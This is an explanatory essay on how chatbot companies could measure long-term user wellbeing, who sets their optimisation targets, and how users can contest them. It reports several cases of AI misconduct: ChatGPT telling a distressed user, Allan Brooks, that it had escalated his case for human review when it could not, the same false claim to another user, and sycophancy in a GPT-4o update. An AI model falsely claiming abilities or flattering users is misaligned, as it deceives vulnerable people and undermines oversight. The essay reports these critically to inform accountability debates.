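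A company should therefore distrust a narrow win. It could also follow the OECD's advice to report the share of people below some threshold alongside the average, which would show that chatbot B had left Ruth at 2.

### How many people a comparison takes

To compare two versions, a company assigns users to them at random and later asks everyone how they are doing. The number of people it needs in each group is about

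n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the difference between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a d of 0.1 is a difference of 0.2 points.

The company needs fewer people if it also surveys them at the start, as Kirk and colleagues did with questionnaires on general wellbeing, loneliness, depression and anxiety. Someone who was unhappy before the trial will probably be unhappy after it, and adjusting for the first score removes that part of the variation. If the two scores correlate at r, the required number falls from n to n × (1 − r²).

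| | To detect an effect of 0.1 | To detect an effect of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline score | 1,570 per group | 6,280 per group |
| Baseline correlates 0.5 with the outcome | 1,180 per group | 4,710 per group |
| Baseline correlates 0.7 with the outcome | 800 per group | 3,200 per group |

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic for a good questionnaire over some months, but optimistic for a single question.

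These samples are tiny for the biggest companies. Two groups of 6,280 would be fewer than 2 in every 100,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, so OpenAI could easily detect an effect of 0.05. A company whose companion app has 20,000 users would struggle to do so. The OECD asks for at least 2,000 respondents, and ideally 5,000, to describe a whole country. *Measuring Well-being*, the Hume Initiative's guidelines for emotionally responsive AI, calls for the largest high-risk applications to survey at least 10,000 randomly chosen users every day.

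Other events in people's lives are less of a problem when the company assigns users to chatbot versions at random. Denton and colleagues point out that many other influences act on users alongside AI, which makes it hard to trace an outcome to a model's behaviour. At an effect of 0.1, the version of the chatbot accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation between people, and things like Ruth's new job and her bad winter account for the rest. But random assignment puts about the same number of new jobs and bad winters in each group, so the company can compare the averages without knowing about any of them.

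Adaptation is a bigger problem, because people get used to both good and bad changes. Anderson and colleagues therefore argue against optimising for brief boosts in mood, which may not last. Adaptation also makes lasting effects harder to detect. If an effect of 0.1 after one month halves every three months, it is 0.05 after four months and 0.025 after seven, and the company needs four times as many people to detect it each time it halves. A late survey could also miss real harm. The housebound widower may report the same 6 as before once he has stopped expecting visitors. The company would have to survey people several times and ask about friends and sleep as well as satisfaction.

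Drop-out is a worse problem, because a larger sample doesn't fix it. In the year-long survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, most participants didn't return for the second round. A survey of active users would also have missed the people who had given up chatbots. Suppose that 80% of each of two chatbots' users score 7 and 20% score 4, for an average of 6.4. If half of one chatbot's unhappy users don't answer and everyone else does, its measured average rises to 6.7. That error is larger than the fifth of a point the company was looking for.

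Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which jointly models who comes back and how they are doing. It works best with a factor that affects whether people reply but not how happy they are, which a company could create by randomly varying the number of reminders or the payment. If people who needed three reminders were unhappier than those who needed one, the people who never replied would probably be unhappier still.

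### Why one conversation can't be scored this way

Suppose one version of a chatbot raises users' wellbeing scores by 0.1 standard deviations more than another. If the company picks one user of each version at random, the user of the better version will have the higher score only 53% of the time. If it used such pairs as training labels, instead of a rater's choice between two answers, 47% of the labels would favour the worse version.

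Those labels would at least apply to whole versions. To train on outcomes, the company must also work out which answers caused them, which is known as the credit-assignment problem. Ruth may receive 300 answers in a month, including recipes, a tax question and the one about her partner. If her score falls and the company blames all 300 equally, it penalises even a good recipe. In principle these mistakes average out, because recipes turn up in good months as often as in bad ones, but that takes a huge number of people.

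If one kind of answer lowers wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations and a company shows it to a random 5% of users, the company would have to follow about 66,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. That study would cover only one kind of answer, and a model needs guidance on thousands. If the company tested 1,000 kinds of answer that had no effect, at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would look helpful or harmful by chance. Anderson and colleagues argue that training therefore drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, such as engagement, even when everyone agrees that later outcomes matter more.

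### Predicting next year from this month

A company that can't wait a year might predict the outcome from early signs. Economists call the prediction a surrogate index. The company takes past users whose early signs and later wellbeing it knows, and fits a formula such as

life satisfaction after a year = 6 + 0.2 × (evenings with friends per week) − 0.5 × (1 if the user has regrets, 0 if not)

It then runs a one-month experiment. If a new version raises the average number of evenings with friends by 0.1 and cuts the share of users with regrets from 24% to 18%, the predicted gain is 0.02 + 0.03, or 0.05 points.

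According to *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026), the method requires random assignment in the experiment and two further assumptions. The first is *surrogacy*, meaning that once a user's early signs and background are known, knowing which version she had does not improve the prediction of her later outcome. The second is *comparability*, meaning that early signs predict the later outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

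A change to the chatbot can break both assumptions. Surrogacy fails if, for example, the new version makes people trust their own judgment less, which hurts them next year but doesn't show up in regrets or evenings with friends. Or the old data may come from people whose regrets faded because they sorted out their problems, while the new chatbot talks people out of regret. The formula would still add 0.03 points for a drop in regret that might be worth nothing. The index is most reliable for changes that resemble past ones, so it is weakest when a model behaves in a new way, which is when a company most needs it.

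Adding more signs doesn't necessarily help. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that an index can mislead even if the whole effect passes through the early signs. For example, cheerful people may rate conversations highly and also be doing well a year later, so the index would give weight to ratings even though raising them helps nobody. Daily use adds another difficulty, because signs from the first month can't reflect what the chatbot will do in the eleventh. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) handles this by predicting each period from the one before, which requires a surrogacy assumption at every step.

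Companies have a lot of experience predicting long-term effects from short-term results. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and the long run. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. The simplest predictor, an early reading of the same measure, was often hard to improve on. For wellbeing, this suggests asking the life-satisfaction question after a month instead of building an elaborate index.

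But the exceptions are mostly changes to the quality of content, which is where a chatbot company should worry most. Facebook once removed some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. They were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Flattery from a chatbot could plausibly raise use at first and lower it later in the same way. The platforms were also predicting business results such as daily use, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for wellbeing.

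Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. A company can also use such experiments to improve the index, by learning how early effects relate to later ones. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) finds that this approach needs weaker assumptions than a formula fitted to individual users. However, it requires at least as many completed experiments as there are early readings, and usually far more. With twelve weekly readings, a company would have to complete more than a dozen experiments before it could use the index.

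### Trials, logs and simulated users

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led by Google researchers, compares three ways of studying how chatbots affect people over time.

| Method | What it is good for | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Showing that the chatbot caused a change | Drop-out; people act differently when they know researchers are watching; most trials last only weeks |
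| Field studies of real use | Seeing ordinary behaviour across many tasks and kinds of people | They can't establish causes; companies hold most of the data; users may reveal more than they agreed to share |
| Simulated users | Testing situations too dangerous for real people | Simulated people become unrealistic over time, follow stereotypes and can't reveal risks missing from the training data |

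Mitchell and colleagues want researchers to combine these methods. An A/B test with a follow-up survey already combines two of them, because it randomly assigns real users in their daily lives. Researchers outside OpenAI can't run one on ChatGPT, though some projects now let users donate their chat histories.

The preprint also explains why long records need different analysis from single conversations. Someone who mentions depression ten times in one evening may be curious or writing an essay, while someone who mentions it once a week for ten weeks may be in trouble. The two records contain about the same amount of text, and language models are poor at tracking the time between messages. People's goals also change over months, so measuring progress towards a goal they set in January may be meaningless by autumn.

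Having a model estimate wellbeing from what people write would be more convenient than surveying them, though a user may feel despair and never mention it. Mitchell and colleagues see some promise in this approach but warn that such estimates are only weak approximations until researchers validate them.

Simulated users have a narrower use, which is testing how an assistant behaves. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) builds them from real people's long chat histories and introduces a mental-health crisis after a stretch of everyday conversation. Researchers can check whether an assistant with a memory responds in time, without putting anyone at risk. A simulation of Ruth could show what the assistant would say to her over six months, but not whether she would be better off for hearing it, because the simulation has no life outside the conversation.

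### The privacy cost of asking

A company that trains on outcomes has to link each user's follow-up answers to their conversations. Anyone who got hold of Ruth's file could read that she had asked whether to leave her partner, and how unhappy she was a month later. The file would also include information about her partner, who had not agreed to this. For this reason, Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to collect as little data as possible.

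Comparing two versions takes much less information. The company needs to know which version each person had and what she answered, and it can throw away the rest. It can even avoid knowing any one person's true answer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend local differential privacy, which adds noise to data before it leaves the user's device. In a simple form, the device secretly flips a coin when Ruth answers whether she regrets her decision. On heads it sends her real answer, and on tails it sends "yes" or "no" at random. A "yes" from Ruth then proves little, but the company can still work out the overall rate:

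true rate = 2 × reported rate − 0.5

If 18% of one group and 24% of the other have regrets, the reported rates are 34% and 37%. The gap is half as wide, so the company needs about 4,000 replies per version instead of the 720 calculated earlier. A large company can easily collect that many. The same noise would severely damage training, where each answer is used to judge a particular conversation.

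People may also change their minds about taking part. Mitchell and colleagues propose *dynamic consent*, which lets users change their permissions during a study instead of signing one form at the start. A company can delete a user's survey answers in seconds, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from them.

### Auditing without training

Anderson and colleagues would have companies start by using wellbeing surveys to audit their models, without training on the answers. Mitchell and colleagues are more eager to use long-term measures as limits or rewards during training, because current methods account only for people's immediate preferences. Denton and colleagues also complain that developers usually get evidence about long-term effects after they have built a model, and that this evidence rarely influences how they train or evaluate it.

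This complaint has some merit, because an audit that finds users worse off doesn't identify what to fix. But engineers could read conversations from volunteers, form a theory (the model takes sides too quickly, say), change that behaviour and run the audit again. This is slower than training on the score, but it avoids directly rewarding the model for influencing the survey, a danger the previous section described.

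An audit still optimises for the score to some extent if the company releases whichever version scores best. Suppose it tests ten versions that are equally good for people, with 1,570 users each. The winner will on average look 0.04 standard deviations better than the rest by luck alone. The company can correct for this by testing the winner again on new users. It should also decide beforehand what would count as harm, as *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends, so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

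The data are precise enough to use the audit as a guardrail metric. With 6,280 people per version, the margin of error on the difference between versions is about 0.035 standard deviations. A company could refuse to release a model unless the survey ruled out a fall in life satisfaction of more than 0.05 standard deviations. The company would only have to believe that a clear fall is a bad sign, even if life satisfaction doesn't capture everything worth having.

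Training on outcomes is easier to defend when the outcome is narrow, arrives soon and is easy to check, such as whether Ruth saved the $3,000 she was aiming for. For broader outcomes, a company could train an experimental version on one set of follow-up questions and judge it by others kept out of training, such as questions about sleep or time with friends. If answers improve only for the questions used in training, the company should stop using those answers as a target.

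## Who sets the targets now, and how users can contest them

The company that trains a chatbot chooses the target, and no user or outside body has to approve it. Within the company, the people who write rules for how the model should behave usually share this work with the people who set goals for the product.

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have written parts of it, and people from research, product, safety, legal and other departments approve the final version. OpenAI is much less open about its product goals. Outsiders know about its goal of increasing daily active users by 5% only because the New York Times reported it.

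Microsoft divides the work too. Mustafa Suleyman's team had optimised Copilot for the rate of successful sessions. In March 2026 he handed the product to another executive to concentrate on building models, and in September his division published a draft code of conduct for those models. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that the company worked on the draft for five to six months, consulted experts and gave the public six weeks to comment. Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of it with a few colleagues.

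### What the published rules cover

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term interests | The model may raise what a user might regret, but she decides | Claude should care about a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | The model should refuse to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user |
| Engagement and dependence | The model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI | Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is | The model should discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment |
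| Weight of any score | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI gives the example of someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made. Under this guidance, it could point out to Ruth that she had described only one quarrel, and would then write the break-up message if she still wanted it.

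OpenAI also tells the model not to assume that users want a particular point of view, though they can ask for one, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). On style, however, OpenAI treats users' feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. This could still lead the model to tell users what they want to hear, because training a model to sound warmer can also make it more likely to agree with them.

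On engagement, the October 2025 version has a rule called "No other objectives", in which OpenAI (2025) forbids the model to pursue revenue or push upgrades. In the example, a user who is short of money asks about the paid plan, and a good answer mentions that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI describes the rule as a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

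Somebody at OpenAI still has to decide which time users spend with the model is beneficial. The rule also mainly governs what the model tries to do in a conversation. A model could follow it perfectly and still have been chosen because its manner brought more users back in an A/B test. The model would have no revenue goal of its own, because the company applied that goal when choosing it.

Anthropic's main test for reliance on Claude is whether the user would endorse it if she thought about it. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, and then Claude can simply write it. If she has said she wants to improve, Claude should teach her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. This is close to letting each user set the goal, except that Claude often has to guess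 what she would endorse.

InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes how Microsoft plans to check its models against its code for human oversight. Microsoft picked 15 behaviours, including support for human autonomy, and broke each into smaller features that a grader can score. One test checks whether the model makes clear that it is artificial when a user seeks an emotional bond. Microsoft concedes that many of the behaviours may conflict, and that suitable measures of human wellbeing are still an open question.

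Microsoft and OpenAI both rank the business that builds a product on their models above the person who uses it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* lists Microsoft's priorities in order as absolute constraints, the business's policies, and the user's preferences. A business that builds a companion app on either company's model could therefore set the app's goals, within limits, and the user's wishes would come after them. OpenAI expects developers who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors, which assumes that users can tell how a developer has restricted them.

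None of the three documents gives the weight of any score. OpenAI calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and tries to keep training recipes out of it. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used it to train a model. Ruth could read all three without learning whether her return the next day had any weight.

A published rule also can't control a score by itself. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model excessively sycophantic, even though the company's Spec prohibited this. It tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' published rules, using the developers' own models as judges, and found that the tested models often broke the rules. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI admits its models still don't fully follow the Spec.

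The documents are still useful to critics. OpenAI argues that a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and that is true of sycophancy. The Spec forbids it, so when a user reports flattery, OpenAI can't reply that the model is working as intended. A user who objects to return visits being rewarded has no such rule to cite.

### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI also takes outside advice on what healthy use looks like. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reports that the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI began in October 2025 with eight members, from institutions including Harvard Medical School, Stanford and Oxford. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) named only six:

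| Member | Field |
|---|---|
| David Bickham | Young people's use of social media |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Children's development and AI |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Psychology and digital games for mental health |
| David Mohr | Technology for treating depression and anxiety |
| Robert Ross | Public health and philanthropy |

One of the missing names is Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher on technology and behaviour. The announcement gives no reason for the change. The news report *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised the original line-up for lacking such an expert.

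The council's members advise OpenAI, ask questions and help it define healthy interactions, while OpenAI remains "responsible for the decisions". Some of their advice has affected the product. OpenAI consulted individual members on which parental controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. But the announcement does not give the council a right to see reward weights, delay a launch or publish its advice.

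A plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT showed the council's limits in early 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that members unanimously opposed the plan at a meeting in January, partly because users might become emotionally dependent, and that OpenAI still intended to go ahead. The company then postponed the feature, and in March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. The council may have contributed to this outcome, but staff and investors had also objected. Without a published record of the council's advice and OpenAI's response, outsiders can't tell how much the council influenced the decision.

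### Does revenue constrain the choice?

OpenAI responds that people subscribe because ChatGPT helps them, so its interests match theirs. A flat monthly fee partly supports this argument. If Ruth pays $20 a month, OpenAI earns the same whether she sends 50 messages or 500, and it has to pay for the computing power each extra message uses. It therefore has no direct reason to lengthen her conversations.

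The company has a reason to keep a user subscribed, and she may renew because the chatbot is useful or because she can't stop using it. Anderson and colleagues add that retention goals and usage-based pricing reward continued interaction even when less would be better for the user. Most users don't subscribe, however. In late 2025, the Financial Times put the share of ChatGPT's users who paid at about 5%.

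Advertising brings in money from the rest, and it changes the arithmetic:

monthly revenue from a user = messages × share of messages with an ad × price per ad

Suppose a user sends 300 messages a month, one in ten comes with an ad, and each ad earns 3 cents. The company makes 90 cents a month from her. If a chattier version of the model gets her to send 10% more messages, it makes 99 cents. Across 500 million users, the extra 9 cents comes to $45 million a month. The company only has to choose the version that earned more, without training the model to sell anything.

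OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States, and began the following month with adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that no ads would appear near sensitive subjects such as mental health or politics. Users could turn off ad personalisation or pay for an ad-free plan. OpenAI also said that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. This promise is the most relevant to the target, but outsiders have no way to check it.

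Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI as a researcher, resigned as the test began and explained why in the New York Times. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules later, as she thought had happened at Facebook, though she didn't object to advertising itself and expected the first ads to follow the company's principles. She also doubted the promise about time spent, because OpenAI was reportedly already trying to increase daily active users. Anthropic made a similar argument that month when it promised to keep Claude free of ads, saying that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to optimise for engagement.

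There is no public evidence that advertising has changed how OpenAI trains its models. There is better evidence that commercial pressure in general affects its choices. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in his "Code Orange" message that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A company that sees a safety improvement partly as a loss of appeal is under pressure to reverse it. But OpenAI had already accepted that loss, and it kept working to reduce emotional reliance after the message. So pursuing some targets costs revenue, but a company can still choose them. The pressure is probably hardest to resist when a rival is gaining users and the harm develops too slowly to appear in any report.

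### Allan Brooks reports a fault

The best-documented attempt by a user to tell a company it made the wrong choice is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian. Over nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation, which is longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined.

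In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) writes that when Brooks realised he had been misled, he told ChatGPT that someone had to report this to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked if that was true, it said that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident.

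ChatGPT had made this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review or see whether any automatic system has flagged a conversation. ChatGPT similarly misled another distressed user, who believed it was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Police killed him in April 2025 in what Adler calls a suicide.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described severe psychological harm, warned that others might fare worse, and offered the transcripts. After some automated messages, the team explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He asked for the safety or legal team. Support replied with a general note about chatbots making mistakes and invited him to click thumbs-down on any bad answer. He wrote a third time, attaching files of excerpts, and still saw no sign that anyone had read them.

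Adler sympathises with the support team, which gets an enormous number of messages and includes many people with no crisis training. But OpenAI had some of the means to find the case itself. When Adler ran OpenAI's safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler recommends giving a chatbot an accurate list of what it can do and regularly testing whether it describes itself honestly. This would take little effort and would at least have sent Brooks to the support team a few hours sooner.

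### How the routes compare

When judging any route for a complaint, it helps to ask whether users learn what the target is and the reasons for it, whether their complaints reach someone with the power to change it, and whether they get an answer and a remedy.

| Route | Learns the target? | Gets reasons? | Reaches someone with power? | Gets an answer? | Gets a remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down | No | No | Only as part of a total | No | No |
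| Support request, as in Brooks's case | No | No | No sign of it | Yes, but not to his complaint | No |
| Comment on the published rules | The rules, but not the scores | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes, to the public as a whole | A possible change to later models |
| Leaving with one's data | No | No | Only as a lost user | No | A different product |
| Protest over GPT-4o | No | In part | Yes | Yes | For paying users, for six months |
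| Data-protection request | No | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, by law | A copy, correction or deletion |
| Complaint to a regulator | Rarely | If the regulator rules | If the regulator acts | Often | Rarely for the user herself |
| Lawsuit | Possibly, from company documents | In a judgment | Yes | Yes | Money, and sometimes changes |

The thumbs-down button is the easiest way for users to contest a target, but also the weakest. They can use it to report that they disliked an answer but not to ask the company to stop training on clicks, and a click made in protest still counts towards the score they object to.

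Users get further by commenting on the published rules. OpenAI asked readers of the October 2026 Spec where they disagreed with it, and Microsoft says it will publish what it learned from comments on its draft. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says that "no single person or institution" should define ideal behaviour for everyone, but the company kept the final say over the public's suggestions. It explained why it rejected some of them, while Brooks got no such explanation. But people can comment only on what a company publishes, and no company has published its scores for comment.

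Leaving is easy for a user who wants a spreadsheet formula. ChatGPT lets people download their conversations, and some rivals can import what another assistant has remembered. Leaving is harder for someone who has grown attached to one model, because she can take her history but not the model. The company also learns little when a user leaves. If Ruth deletes her account because she regrets the break-up, the retention figure falls by one user, just as it would if she had found a cheaper assistant.

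### The GPT-4o protests

Users have clearly won only one dispute over a target. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. About a day later, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. He later said that withdrawing a model people relied on so suddenly had been a mistake, and that users would get notice of any future retirement.

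The protest drew an answer from the person in charge and led to a remedy, both faster than any other route could have. But only paying users got the remedy, although users on the free plan had lost the same model. This suggests that the risk of cancelled subscriptions mattered at least as much as the users' reasons.

In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it gave two weeks' notice and reasons, saying that newer models had taken on much of what people liked about GPT-4o and that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That percentage understates demand because most users could no longer choose the model. If about 5% of users were paying, 0.1% of all users would be about 2% of those who could choose it. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model as planned.

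It is hard to say whether the protesters were defending their wellbeing. If users' own choices define a good outcome, OpenAI overruled hundreds of thousands of people who knew what they wanted. But OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and it now counts the attachment that drove the protest as a possible sign of harm. Each account is probably true of some users. OpenAI could have asked a sample of users how they were doing before and after the retirement, and published the results.

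### Rights, regulators and courts

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Ruth a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, normally within a month. The copy should include her conversations and ratings, and probably any safety flag on her account. Brooks could have used a right like this to check whether the alerts ChatGPT described existed. The copy would not reveal the company's target, because the weight a company puts on return visits is not data about any one person. People can demand an explanation of the logic behind some automated decisions, but only those with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. A chatbot's advice to leave a partner is unlikely to qualify.

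Ruth can also have her data deleted, but this doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Her partner has rights too, in principle, because the conversation contains information about him. But the company may be unable to identify him from her messages, and it can't hand over her private conversation to satisfy his request.

Regulators can demand information that users can't. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test for harm. Those questions directly concern what the companies optimise for. But the Commission collects consumers' complaints to spot patterns and doesn't resolve individual complaints, so someone like Brooks could contribute to an inquiry without getting a reply about his own case.

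European data-protection authorities must handle individual complaints, though they do so slowly. Italy's authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data in February 2023, and in 2025 it fined the app's maker €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data and for failing to keep children out. The authority didn't rule on whether an app may train a companion to keep people attached, and the money went to the state.

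Lawsuits are the most powerful way to contest a company's targets, for the few people who can bring them. A court can order a company to hand over internal documents, including test results and records of launch decisions, and can award damages. Brooks sued OpenAI in California in November 2025, in one of seven cases that two legal groups filed together. The complaints allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early and designed it to keep people engaged. If such a case reached trial, the public could learn more about the scores behind GPT-4o than it has from any company document.

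Many cases never reach a ruling. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers, without disclosing the terms. A settlement may be the best outcome for a family, but it leaves other users without a ruling or the reasons for one. OpenAI's terms also send most disputes with American users to private arbitration. And the law mostly compensates serious injury, so a court is unlikely to make the company pay for the relationship Ruth lost after getting one-sided advice.

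### Proposals for disclosure, audit and appeal

Users' objections mostly reach someone with power through routes that make a company answer in public or in court. Reform proposals aim for some of the same effect without waiting for a disaster.

The simplest option is to make companies publish a list of the measures they use as targets. One entry might read: "Return within seven days: not used in training, used to choose between versions, included in goals for the ChatGPT team." Ruth could then at least know which measures she was objecting to and how the company used them.

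Companies may reply that such statements would help competitors and confuse everyone else. The worry about competitors seems exaggerated, since Meta has already published the exact weights it put on heart reactions and what happened at each one. The worry about confusion is more serious, because a weight means little by itself. A reward's influence depends roughly on

weight × how widely its scores vary between answers

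Suppose a company gives correctness a weight of 0.8 and user approval a weight of 0.2. If correctness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and approval scores have a standard deviation of 3, weighting changes these to 0.4 and 0.6. The company could truthfully say that it weights correctness four times as heavily, even though approval has more influence on the model. Users would learn more if the company published how often ignoring a given measure would have changed which answer it chose or which version it released.

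Somebody also has to check that the statement is true. Outsiders can test a model's behaviour, as *SpecEval* did, but they can't tell from its answers what a company's staff were told to maximise. An auditor with access to training records, A/B tests and internal goals could find out. Hitzig suggested independent oversight with binding authority over how OpenAI uses conversational data for ads, and the same idea could apply to targets. A more modest step would be to let the Expert Council publish its advice and to require OpenAI to reply.

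Critics of audits point out that auditors may depend on the companies that pay them, and that nobody agrees on how to measure wellbeing. A regulator could reduce the first problem by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee. The second problem is less serious than it seems, because auditors don't need an agreed measure of wellbeing to check whether a company uses return visits to choose its models. Without one, though, they could confirm only that a company had told the truth about its target, not that the target was good for people.

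Appeals are the hardest part to design. The EU's rules for online platforms offer a model, since they let users challenge the removal of a post, first with the platform and then with an independent body. A chatbot company could give each serious complaint a case number, a human reader and a reply with reasons within a fixed time. If one in every 100,000 weekly users made a complaint as serious as Brooks's each week, a service with 800 million weekly users would get 8,000 a week. At half an hour each, these would take about 100 full-time staff, which a company of OpenAI's size could afford. Longer cases would require more staff, and telling users how to complain would certainly bring in more complaints.

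A chatbot company can't retrain its model for one person the way a platform can restore one deleted post. An appeal could still get Ruth something smaller, such as a correction to what the assistant remembers about her, a refund or an honest account of what went wrong. Changing the target would take many similar complaints. The company could promise that when, say, 500 people report the same fault, the staff responsible will review the target and publish their decision.

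This would give more influence to organised and articulate users, as the GPT-4o protests did, and less to people who are content or too unwell to write. The company could partly correct for this by checking each wave of complaints against a survey of randomly chosen users before changing anything. It would also need to accept complaints from people without an account, such as Ruth's partner.
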